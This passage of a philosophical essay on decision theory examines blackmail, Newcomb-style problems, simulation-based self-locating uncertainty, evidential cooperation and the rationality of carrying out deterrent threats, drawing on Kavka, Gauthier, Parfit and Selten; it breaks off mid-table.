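Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the type of person who pays, and to commit to paying if one can. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or to call it an irrational act that flows from a rational disposition. Carlsmith leans towards the view that there are different ways of making decisions, with different results, and no further facts about what is truly rational. On that view, the label matters little. He considers a violation of Guaranteed Payoffs, which he describes as "burning money for certain",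 a serious drawback of a theory but not a decisive reason to reject it.

The view that the dispute is only verbal fits two spectators better than it fits the target. The spectators can agree on every fact and argue only about the word "rational", but a target that agrees with both of them still has 24 hours to pay or refuse. If "rational" is only a label for an option, the target needs some other basis for choosing. If the word is meant to guide the choice, the spectators disagree about what the target should do, and their dispute is about more than language.

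Carlsmith also warns people who take one box in Newcomb's problem that they may not be able to keep Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose a long-dead predictor left the two boxes in an attic. The agent takes only the opaque box, carries it downstairs and opens it. The other box is still in the attic with $1,000 inside. The agent now knows what both boxes contain, so by Guaranteed Payoffs it should go back up for the $1,000, whether or not it found the million.

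Suppose the predictor had forecast, with 99% accuracy, whether the agent would end up with both boxes. An agent who would go back for the $1,000 in the attic can expect $11,000, the same as someone who takes both boxes at the start, while an agent who would leave it there can expect $990,000. A follower of EDT would therefore have to put the second box out of reach before opening the first.

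## What the observation leaves uncertain: simulations, copies and similar agents elsewhere

Guaranteed Payoffs covers only an agent who knows everything that bears on its payoffs. A target that has read the letter in mechanical blackmail may not meet this condition, though it seems to. It may not know whether it is the real target or a simulation that the threatener is running to make her forecast, and it usually doesn't know how people who think as it does respond to similar threats elsewhere. Either uncertainty can give the target a reason to refuse, even if it conditions on everything it has observed.

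### The reader may be the simulation

Suppose the threatener makes her forecast by showing the letter to a simulation of the target and watching what it does. She starts the program and sends the real letter if the simulation pays, and does nothing if it refuses. The simulation must be unable to tell that it is a simulation, or its response would be poor evidence of how the real target would respond. Anyone reading the letter therefore doesn't know which of several subjectively identical agents they are, which is called self-locating uncertainty.

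Radford Neal, Scott Aaronson and others have made this point about Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation. A follower of CDT thinks it equally likely that it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If it is real, taking one box is worth $1,000 less. On average, taking one box is better by

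0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT now recommends taking only one box, for purely causal reasons. This calculation and the blackmail calculation below both assume that the simulation cares about the real agent's money.

Blackmail is more complicated, because the real target reads a letter only if the simulation pays. An agent that follows CDT treats what the other instance of itself would do as fixed, so whether it pays depends on what it expects that instance to do.

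| What the target expects to do | Who reads the letter | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The simulation and the real target | −$1,000 | −$500,000 |
| Refuse | Only the simulation | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

A target that expects to pay assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation. Paying loses $1,000 either way, because if the simulation pays, the real target is threatened and also pays. Refusing prevents the threat if the target is the simulation, but loses $1,000,000 if it is real. The average loss from refusing is therefore $500,000, so the target pays.

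If the target expects to refuse, it can deduce that it is the simulation, because the real target will never get a letter. It therefore refuses, since refusing costs nothing and paying would cause the threatener to start the program against a real target who would refuse and lose $1,000,000.

Both choices are ratifiable, since each looks best to a target that is confident of making it. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, only one-boxing is ratifiable. The simulation and the real agent both face the boxes whatever either of them does, so taking only the opaque box looks better whichever choice the agent expects to make.

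The argument for refusing still holds if the threatener has a small error rate. Suppose the threatener simulates 9,999 of every 10,000 targets and threatens the remaining one without checking. A target that is going to refuse and is reading the letter then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. It is almost certainly a simulation, and its refusal will protect the real target. If the threatener didn't use simulations, the reader would know that it was the rare refuser who had been threatened anyway.

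### Counting the readers

The probability that one is the simulation can be controversial. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a fair coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. On heads, she fills box B with probability one half.

This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Here the agent faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails, counting the simulation. "Halfers" argue that facing the boxes gives no information about the coin, since the agent would face them at least once either way. They keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the agent has a 1 in 4 chance of being simulated.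 "Thirders" consider three positions the agent could be in: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. They weight each position by the expected number of agents in it, which is the same for all three, so the agent has a 1 in 3 chance of being simulated.

With $1,000,000 at stake, both views lead a follower of CDT to take one box. If box B would hold only $2,500, the two views lead to different choices. Before the predictor acts, taking one box is the better policy, worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, compared with 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625 for taking both. A thirder who follows CDT compares a gain of $833 (a third of $2,500) with a loss of $667 (two thirds of $1,000) and takes one box. A halfer who follows CDT compares a gain of $625 (a quarter of $2,500) with a loss of $750 (three quarters of $1,000) and takes both.

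The general form of thirding is often called the self-indication assumption (SIA). According to SIA, the probability of being in a given position is proportional to the expected number of agents in that position.

### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

A general result explains why thirding agrees with the better policy. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if all the relevant dependence runs through exact copies of the agent, then any policy that is best by the probabilities held beforehand is also ratifiable under CDT with SIA. Jessica Taylor gave a version for agents without memory in 2016. People sometimes abbreviate the general result as "UDT = CDT + SIA", where UDT is updateless decision theory.

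Mechanical blackmail shows why it holds. Let p be the probability that the target pays on reading the letter. The threatener makes a threat only if the simulation pays, so the value of the policy beforehand is

V(p) = p × [p × (−$1,000) + (1 − p) × (−$1,000,000)] = −$1,000,000p + $999,000p².

If p rises slightly, V(p) changes at the rate

−$1,000,000 + $1,998,000p.

Now take the viewpoint of someone reading the letter. The simulation always reads it, and the real target reads it with probability p, so SIA gives them probabilities of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Weighting what paying would cause in each position by these figures, a follower of CDT finds that paying is better than refusing by

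(−$1,000,000 + $1,998,000p) / (1 + p).

This is the same expression except for the divisor, which is always positive. CDT with SIA therefore favours paying exactly when a slightly greater tendency to pay would have improved the policy. No small change improves the best policy, so an agent using CDT with SIA has no reason to depart from it.

The converse fails, so the equals sign in the slogan is misleading. A policy such as always paying can be better than any slight variation on it and still be much worse than a distant alternative. If a payer became slightly more inclined to refuse, the real target would sometimes refuse a threat that the simulation's payment had caused. A third ratifiable policy is to pay with a probability of about 50.05%. Paying and refusing then look equally good, so the target has no reason to change, although its expected loss of about $250,250 is the largest for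 any probability of paying.

Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as three simulations of Dorothea, where Theodora has a 5 in 6 chance of doing what most of the three do. By thirding, Dorothea has a 6 in 7 chance of being one of the six simulations. CDT ratifies three of her policies: never cooperating, cooperating 36% of the time and cooperating 88% of the time. Of all her possible policies, cooperating 88% of the time is the best and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst.

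An agent can get stuck like this without any predictor. For example, a forgetful driver has to pass two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best policy is never to exit. But a driver who expects to take every exit can infer that this must be the first one. Leaving now looks better to that driver, because it is worth 1, while driving on would lead to taking the second exit for 0.

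The simulation argument therefore permits a follower of CDT to refuse but does not require it. Adding a rule that the target should choose the best of its ratifiable policies would mean comparing V(0) with V(1), and V uses the probabilities held before anyone read the letter. The target would then be using the updateless standard that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

CDT with SIA can also ratify refusing when refusing is the worse policy. If one threatener in 500 threatens everybody, a policy of refusing loses $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Yet a reader who expects to refuse is still 99.8% likely to be a simulation, and so keeps refusing.

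### EDT and double counting

A follower of EDT treats its act as evidence about what every instance of itself does. If it refuses, the simulation also refuses, so no real letter exists and the loss is zero. If it pays, both pay and the loss is $1,000. EDT therefore recommends refusing, regardless of whether the target expected to pay. EDT usually recommends paying in mechanical blackmail, but that recommendation depends on the target being sure that it is not a simulation.

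But EDT goes wrong in a different way if it is combined with SIA. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes she can accept a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. She will wake twice after tails and once after heads. Accepting every time has an average value of

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50,

so the better policy is to decline. By SIA, the probability of tails is two thirds when she wakes. EDT also treats her acceptance as evidence that she accepts on the other waking, which doubles the winnings after tails. She therefore values the bet at

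2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = about $0.33,

and accepts. Her two wakings after tails have counted once in the probability and again in the winnings. With the double counting, she would risk up to $4 to win $1, although any stake above $2 loses money on average. CDT with SIA avoids the mistake because it credits each choice only with its own dollar. EDT avoids it if she is a halfer.

The same mistake changes EDT's verdict on XOR blackmail. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the homeowner reading the letter, and she runs this simulation whether or not the house has termites. The simulated homeowner always reads the letter. The real homeowner also reads it if the house is sound and the homeowner pays, or if the house has termites and the homeowner refuses.

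| How EDT counts readers | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Thirding (SIA) | About $6,020 | About $19,802 | Pay |

Reading the letter gives a halfer no evidence about termites, because someone reads it in every case. The probability of termites stays at 1%, and the losses match those calculated before any letter arrived. For a thirder, the number of readers matters. Sound houses have twice as many readers as infested ones if the homeowner pays, and the ratio is reversed if the homeowner refuses, so paying looks like evidence of a sound house.

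FDT would face the same difficulty if its followers updated according to SIA, because it also evaluates a choice by what all the instances do. One remedy for either theory is to stop updating on one's own existence and position. Evidentialists can refuse in both blackmail cases without adopting an updateless theory if they accept halfing, care about the real homeowner's money and face a predictor who simulates.

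### Predictors who do not simulate

One objection is that most predictors don't run simulations. A blackmailer may instead know the target's character or have watched what similar people do. If so, the person reading the threat can't be the blackmailer's simulation of the target.

This objection is weaker than it seems if the target already expects to refuse. Suppose the target thinks there is only a 1% chance that the threatener simulates it, and that she otherwise uses a method that mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. If the target is going to refuse, the chance that a simulation reads the letter is 0.01, and the chance that the real target reads one is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. A refuser who is reading the letter is therefore 99% likely to be a simulation. With the same 1%, a target that expects to pay is still unlikely to be a simulation when it reads a letter, because the real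 target will certainly get one. And if the target is sure that the threatener doesn't simulate it, CDT recommends paying as before.

Cooper and colleagues consider the bolder reply that the agent should identify with the forecast even if nobody runs a simulation. On this view, whether an agent might be something else depends only on how that thing functions. If the forecast will match what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself.

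They develop this idea for imperfect matches by describing the connection as a function from the agent's probability of each act to the behaviour of whatever depends on the agent. If the function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, some number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. If it only has a slope everywhere, the agent can still assign itself a probability of being the forecast, weighted by how strongly the forecast responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The best policy is then always among those that CDT ratifies.

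No number of simulations can reproduce a predictor whose response jumps at a sharp threshold. A threatener who knew exactly how likely the target was to pay would make a threat only if she expected a profit, which requires a probability just over 99.9%. That threshold doesn't matter here, because a target that always refuses is far below it. But suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker rescues anyone whose chance of paying is at least 99%. The hitchhiker's best policy is then to pay with a probability of exactly 99%. CDT ratifies a mixture only if paying and refusing look equally good, and no fixed probability that the hitchhiker is the driver's forecast makes them equal for every value a hitchhiker might place on being rescued. Cooper and colleagues prove that, when such jumps are possible, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs ensures that CDT will always ratify the best policy.

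These probabilities also seem to be devices for making CDT's arithmetic come out right rather than real uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues point out that they are not unique, because a forecast that could come from one simulation could equally come from two, with the threatener ignoring the extra one. The target's probability of being simulated would change with this choice of model, but the policies that CDT ratifies would not. The method is also meant to select the policy that conditioning on one's policy would favour, which is to take one box even when the predictor only examines the agent's genes. A causal theorist who adopts the method to justify refusing blackmail therefore loses the usual reason for taking both boxes when the prediction rests on a gene.

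The method differs from FDT in what the agent thinks it controls. Cooper and colleagues note that an agent that may be simulated affects either the forecast or its own physical act, but never both. Under FDT, one output determines both, so there is no second outcome in which the agent could get stuck paying.

### Consciousness and selfishness

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the suggestion that the agent might be the simulation, for two reasons. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent, knowing that it is conscious, would then know that it is real.

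Nobody has shown that a model accurate enough to predict a conscious agent would itself be conscious, so a defender would do better to reply that the unconscious simulation would go through the same steps as the real target. If the real target pays because it reasons "I am conscious, so I am real", an accurate simulation produces the same output, and the threatener sends her letter. It would therefore be useful not to rely on the argument, but this doesn't show that the argument is mistaken when a conscious target makes it. If we allow the stipulation, a follower of CDT who knows itself to be conscious should pay.

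The other reason is that decision theorists usually assume self-interest. In mechanical blackmail, a selfish simulation does not care what happens to the real person, so it loses nothing either way, while a selfish real target loses $999,000 more by refusing. With the threatener who fails to check one target in 10,000, a reader who expects to refuse still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, so paying is better by $99.90 on average and refusing is no longer ratifiable.

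Wei Dai raised the same difficulty in the comment on Bomb. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb in Left, an agent who sees one can't tell whether it is real or simulated. A selfish agent will take Right, reasoning that the simulation ends as soon as the choice is made, so the choice matters to the agent only if the agent is real. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as oneself. Dai thinks this may be a problem for applying the theory to people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not for designing AI systems, which need not have such values.

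One commenter replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes. Dai agreed, but pointed out that the agent has not done so. Dai saw no way to argue against an agent who then takes Right without showing that selfish values of this kind are mistaken.

### A copy must have seen the same things

Even an unselfish target can reasonably think it might be the simulation only if the simulation has the same evidence. Anything the target has seen that the simulation has not is enough to tell them apart. For example, if the simulated letter is undated and the real one is dated, a target holding a dated letter knows that it is not the simulation.

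The threatener has a reason to avoid such differences. A target that could tell the letters apart might refuse the undated one and pay the dated one, and she would wrongly forecast a refusal. She also has to simulate any checks the target makes on its situation. If it telephones its bank or consults a lawyer before answering, the simulated target has to receive the same replies. If it doesn't, her forecast may still be accurate, but the real target will learn that it is real as soon as it gets a reply that the simulated one never received.

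The requirement can also lead the theory to recommend something other than the best policy. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Each twin can see which one it is, so ordinary self-locating uncertainty gives neither a reason to cooperate, even if they are certain to choose alike. To recover cooperation, the theory has to let each twin assign some probability to being the one with the other shoes, even while looking at its own. That would be a strange belief, and it departs a long way from ordinary updating.

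### Similar agents elsewhere

A target that knows it is real and that no copy of it is reading the same letter may still not know how people who think like it respond to threats. If its choice is evidence about theirs, EDT takes that into account. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that agents in distant parts of a very large universe could benefit one another in this way without any contact, an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. An agent that helps others gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere also help others, including agents with different values. Johannes Treutlein has since modelled this as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

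Suppose that N other agents each face a threatener who predicts them perfectly, while the target's threatener is slightly fallible, as before. These agents are certain to respond to a letter as the target does, and the target cares about their money as much as its own. If the target pays, the others would pay too, so their threateners send letters and each agent loses $1,000. If the target refuses, the other threateners will have foreseen refusals and sent no letters. Refusing therefore costs the target $999,000 more than paying but saves each of the others $1,000, so EDT recommends refusing only if N is more than 999.

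The threshold is the same as for reputation, but here refusing has no effect on the other agents or their threateners, so a follower of CDT ignores them and pays. A follower of EDT reasons as in the earlier example of two threateners, except that refusing is now evidence about threats to other agents.

More realistic assumptions raise the required N. If the other threateners also mistake one refuser in 10,000 for a payer, each refuser elsewhere loses $100 on average, so refusing saves each of them only $900 and N must be more than 1,110. If the target's refusal raises the probability that each of the others would refuse by only one percentage point, N must be more than 99,900 even with perfect prediction. In counterfactual blackmail, however, refusing costs $50 million more than paying and saves each similar agent elsewhere $100 million, so one such agent is enough if the target's refusal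 raises the probability that it refuses by more than 50 percentage points.

The assumption of equal concern also matters. The argument works for a target that cares considerably more about other targets than about threateners. A target that cares only about its own money gains nothing from refusals elsewhere. One that cares equally about everybody, threateners included, also gains nothing, because each $1,000 payment only moves money from one party to the other.

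### What would screen off the wider correlation

The target would lose this reason for refusing if it had already learned how the other agents respond to threats, because its own response would then be no evidence about them. Knowing the cause of the similarity can have the same effect. For example, if the others resemble the target only because they all read a book that persuades some readers to refuse, and the target knows whom the book persuaded, its own refusal is no further evidence about what the others do.

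Exact self-knowledge is a problem here, as it was in the smoking lesion problem, because a target that already knows it will refuse learns nothing more by refusing. Evidentialists who take one box in Newcomb's problem have to explain why a correlation can survive self-knowledge there, and they need the same explanation here. The correlation may lie in the result of the deliberation, which the target doesn't know until it has finished deliberating. But then the correlation extends only to agents who deliberate similarly. Someone who refuses because of an argument about distant correlations learns little about people who have never considered such arguments.

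The letter can itself screen off much of the evidence that the target's choice would otherwise give about similar agents. The threatener studied the target, so her threat shows that she expected it to pay. If the other agents share its disposition, the letter is evidence that they would pay too. Suppose that, before the letter, the target thought agents of its kind were equally likely to be payers or refusers. The threatener recognises every payer and mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. One payer in 1,000 refuses by a slip, which she doesn't foresee. A target that refuses after getting the letter is then ten times as likely to be a payer who slipped as a refuser she misjudged. Its refusal raises the probability that the others are refusers from almost zero to only about 9%. Even if their own threateners predict them perfectly, it would take about 11,000 of them to make refusing worthwhile.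 As the threatener's error rate falls towards zero, so does the evidence that a refusal gives about the others.

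## Retaliation after an attack, and commitments on both sides

A target that refuses blackmail at least keeps its money, but an agent that retaliates after an attack gains nothing, because the attacker has already done the harm and retaliation only adds to it. If a good policy can ever require a mistaken act, retaliation seems a likely example.

### What retaliation saves and costs

Suppose that an attack costs the agent 100 units of utility and that retaliating costs it a further 50. The probability of an attack is 20% if opponents know that the agent won't retaliate, and 2% if they know that it will. An agent that never retaliates expects to lose

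0.2 × 100 = 20,

and one that always retaliates expects to lose

0.02 × (100 + 50) = 3.

Being a known retaliator therefore saves 17 on average. But an agent that has just been attacked has already lost 100, and retaliating raises the loss to 150. In a one-off encounter, followers of CDT and EDT do not retaliate. The updateless rule requires retaliation, and so does FDT if opponents choose their victims by working out what the agent's decision procedure would do.

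The policy would be worth having even if retaliation hurt the agent much more. If retaliating adds a loss of c, the expected loss is 0.02 × (100 + c), which stays below 20 as long as c is below 900. The best policy could therefore require an agent to do itself almost nine times as much damage as its attacker did.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Philosophers took up this problem because of nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening a nuclear reply. A bluff would probably fail, because the rival would learn of it through leaks or espionage, but a sincere threat would very likely work. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

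Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle, which philosophers rarely defend, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle is reasonable for most intentions, because they matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what the opponent does, and if deterrence succeeds, the agent never performs the act. The agent need not want to retaliate. It wants to have the intention, and it accepts a small risk of having to act on it.

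In a second paradox, Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such an agent might pledge to retaliate, but it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to when the time came. Even if the pledge produced a disposition to retaliate, Kavka denies that this would be a rational intention, because it wouldn't come from the agent's view of its reasons for retaliating. To protect itself by intending to retaliate, the agent would first have to become less rational or less good.

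Kavka's argument is about morality, but a parallel puzzle about rationality arises when forming an intention serves an agent's ends and carrying it out does not. David Gauthier defended retaliation in this version of the puzzle in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), Gauthier reasons that an intention is rational if forming it maximises expected utility, even when performing the intended act would not, and then infers that the act is rational too. Gerald Dworkin argues similarly about morality in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), where he holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

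In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis rejects Gauthier's claim that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts. In a genuine case of this kind, the agent should form the intention but should not retaliate, even though forming the intention may cause the retaliation. Lewis also sees no need for a single verdict on officers who stand ready to retaliate. They have done right by forming the intention, but they are prepared to commit a massacre. He thinks the puzzle has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

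Lewis's two verdicts are consistent, but they don't resolve Kavka's second paradox. An agent that agrees with Lewis knows today that it should not retaliate tomorrow, so it would find it hard to sincerely intend to. In a footnote, Lewis considers an agent that gives itself the intention by implanting a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of the agent's desires, so it seems rational after all. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the agent's other desires.

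### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The question is more complicated when both sides can change their dispositions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. When I say that I will do something unless you comply, I am warning you if doing it would be worse only for you, and threatening you if it would be worse for both of us. A threat-fulfiller always carries out its threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores others' threats.

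Parfit assumes that people are transparent, meaning they can't deceive one another about their dispositions. In his example, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. Killing the slaveholder would not help, because the bomb goes off unless the slaveholder regularly dials a secret number. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer. The slaveholder can see this and so has no reason to make a threat that would only destroy them both.

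Then, by bad luck for both, the slaveholder briefly forgets that the former slave now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. He allows that the person is not irrational, even though the act is, because they are acting on a belief that it was rational to acquire. He rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make oneself believe that it is.

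The coconut case closely matches mechanical blackmail. The threatener usually forecasts correctly and spares anyone who would refuse, but makes one mistake, and the target must decide how to respond. Parfit's verdict is the updateful one. The story illustrates that verdict vividly, but a defender of refusal could accept every detail and reply that the former slave owed their freedom to being someone who would refuse even in this case.

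### Gauthier's change of mind

Ten years later, Gauthier withdrew his defence of carrying out a single failed threat. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he still denies that an agent should always choose the act with the best consequences from then on. He applies this view to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a wealthy scholar who is good at reading intentions will pay someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness and no lasting harm. By morning the money has either arrived or not, so drinking gains nothing. Gauthier says the person should drink, because otherwise a rational person could not have formed the intention.

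But he now holds that, when the time comes, an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

Threats usually fail this test. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers jointly maintain a lane. One proposes to stop, expecting the other to do all the work. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, although they would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the second farmer worse off than if they had never made it. In the numerical example, an agent that retaliates after a single attack loses 150, but would have lost at most 100 if it had made no threat.

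Gauthier had previously held that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out. He changed his mind because of what an agent learns when its threat fails. The agent made the threat expecting to benefit, and now knows that it did not. Gauthier thinks that carrying out the threat anyway would disregard this knowledge. When an assurance succeeds, by contrast, the agent learns only that the assurance worked.

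This puts Gauthier between the two camps. Unlike the updateless rule, his test takes account of what the agent has observed, but it applies to the whole course of action and not only the part that remains. Under this test, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being left in the desert. A target that had committed itself to refusing blackmail should also pay once the letter arrives, because without the commitment it would have lost only $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein credit the 1994 paper with the idea of choosing among overall policies, but its test supports paying when a single threat has already been made.

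Gauthier saw that the test was too strict for risky assurances. Suppose a farmer can get a neighbour's help only by promising to help in return. The exchange then turns out to be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8, and nothing otherwise. Going without help is worth 5. The promise is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, so the farmer would like to make it. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, the farmer should break the promise under the test. The neighbour can foresee this and expects 8 from helping, compared with 9 from not helping, so the neighbour doesn't help.

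His remedy is to apply the test to a general policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. When one competitor cuts them anyway, the firm compares its position with what it would have expected if it had never adopted the policy. Retaliating can pass this test even if the threat failed this time and retaliating brings no further benefit.

The earlier figures show how much success a policy needs. Assume that anyone who attacks a known retaliator would attack anybody. Of every 100 opponents who meet a retaliator, 98 hold back, and 18 of those would have attacked an agent that did not retaliate. Each opponent who held back has therefore saved the agent about

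18/98 × 100 = 18.4.

Retaliating after one attack leaves the agent 50 worse off, so it is justified if at least three opponents held back, but not if only two did. If retaliating made the agent 800 worse off, the policy would still be better in advance, but carrying it out would be justified only if at least 44 opponents had held back. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that, if carried out, would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever make up for.

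It is odd that the decision to retaliate should depend on the agent's past luck in this way. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes this objection by changing the island story. Suppose becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would bring freedom within minutes. If a disposition's past benefits can outweigh the harm it does now, the former slave should still refuse and be blown up. Parfit grants that keeping a promise from which one has gained has some appeal, but he sees none in dying for a disposition merely because it was once useful.

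Parfit suggests that Gauthier could require a disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. That would stop the former slave from refusing, but it would also excuse anyone who could secretly break a promise after collecting the benefit. Once in the city, the hitchhiker no longer benefits from being trustworthy and so keeps the money under this amendment. It is hard to find a principle that requires the hitchhiker to pay without ever counting past benefits.

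MacIntosh returned to the problem in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), arguing that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as the orthodox theory, and so make neither assurances nor threats rational. He thinks a theory can always allow an agent to form the useful intention only if the agent first revises its aim, so that carrying out the intention serves the new aim. An agent that has come to value retaliation for its own sake isn't irrational when it retaliates. But like Schwarz's proud victim of blackmail, it now faces different payoffs, so its conduct doesn't show what an agent with the original aim should do.

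### Subgame perfection

Game theorists also reject retaliation, but by a different argument. We now add the attacker's payoffs to the example. She gains 30 from an unpunished attack and loses 30 overall if the victim retaliates.

| Course of events | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −100 | +30 |
| Attack, retaliation | −150 | −30 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the opponent attacks and the victim would not retaliate. In the other, the opponent holds back because the victim would retaliate. The victim loses nothing by having a strategy of retaliation in the second equilibrium, since it never has to carry it out.

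Reinhard Selten, a German economist, argued in the 1960s that the second equilibrium rests on an empty threat. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, provided the players know exactly which point they have reached. Selten proposed a requirement called subgame perfection, under which the players' strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, even one they will never reach. In the subgame after an attack, only the victim has a move, and it does better by not retaliating, so the attacker expects no retaliation and attacks.

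Subgame perfection extends the demand that Demski drops in single-player games to games with several players. It also makes the same screening-off assumption as CDT and EDT in the simple blackmail case. The past determines which subgame the players are in and what they know there, but players cannot favour a choice within the subgame on the grounds that it made the subgame less likely to occur. The attacker forecasts the victim's response before she moves, but the victim does not take that forecasting into account when evaluating responses.

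Adding an earlier move can restore deterrence, as the bank instruction did in mechanical blackmail. If the victim can visibly bind itself to retaliate before the opponent decides whether to attack, binding itself is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The chain-store game

Selten himself published the best-known challenge to this reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, giving each of them 2, or start a price war, giving each of them 0.

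It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few entrants. A price war costs it 2, and it earns an extra 3 for every later competitor it scares off. If twenty competitors stayed out, the chain would earn 100.

The argument from subgame perfection starts with the twentieth and last town, where the chain has no competitors left to deter. The chain therefore shares the market, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war can't change what will happen in the twentieth, so the chain shares there too. Repeating this step for the other 18 towns shows that every competitor enters and the chain shares every market, for a total payoff of 40.

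Suppose the chain deviates from the theory's solution and fights in each of the first ten towns. Surprisingly, the argument still implies that the eleventh competitor should enter and expect to share the market, because the subgame from that point on has the same solution as before. The ten price wars are treated as mistakes that give no information about whether the chain will fight again. Selten accepted the logic but did not think a sensible manager should follow it. He found it more convincing to fight early entrants and relent only in the last few towns.

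Later economists showed that a small doubt about the chain is enough to change the result. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, analysed versions in which the competitors think the chain might be a type that always fights. A competitor enters the last town unless it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In the second-to-last town, an ordinary chain imitates the fighting type just often enough that, after a price war, the next competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the chain is the fighting type. A price war in the second-to-last town is therefore twice as likely as the chain being the fighting type, so the competitor there stays out if it thinks the chance of facing that type is more than 25%.

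Each additional town remaining halves the minimum probability that competitors must give the fighting type in order to stay out. With ten towns left, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so if competitors initially give the fighting type a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first 11 stay out.

This explains Selten's intuition without abandoning subgame reasoning, because the price wars affect what later competitors believe. The argument therefore depends on reputation. In the last town, an ordinary chain still shares the market after a competitor enters. An agent attacked once by a stranger is always in the same position, because it has no later attackers to deter.

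### When the threatener also chooses a policy

So far, the threatener has mostly acted on a forecast, which makes refusal effective. In counterfactual blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher very risk averse, so she deploys the virus only when she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Parfit mentions the alternative in passing when he says that the slaveholder on the island foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's disposition.

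Suppose the threatener in mechanical blackmail can also choose a policy in advance. She can threaten only targets who would pay, or threaten everyone. Each cell gives the target's result first and hers second, assuming perfect forecasts.

| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only payers | −$1,000, +$1,000 | $0, $0 |
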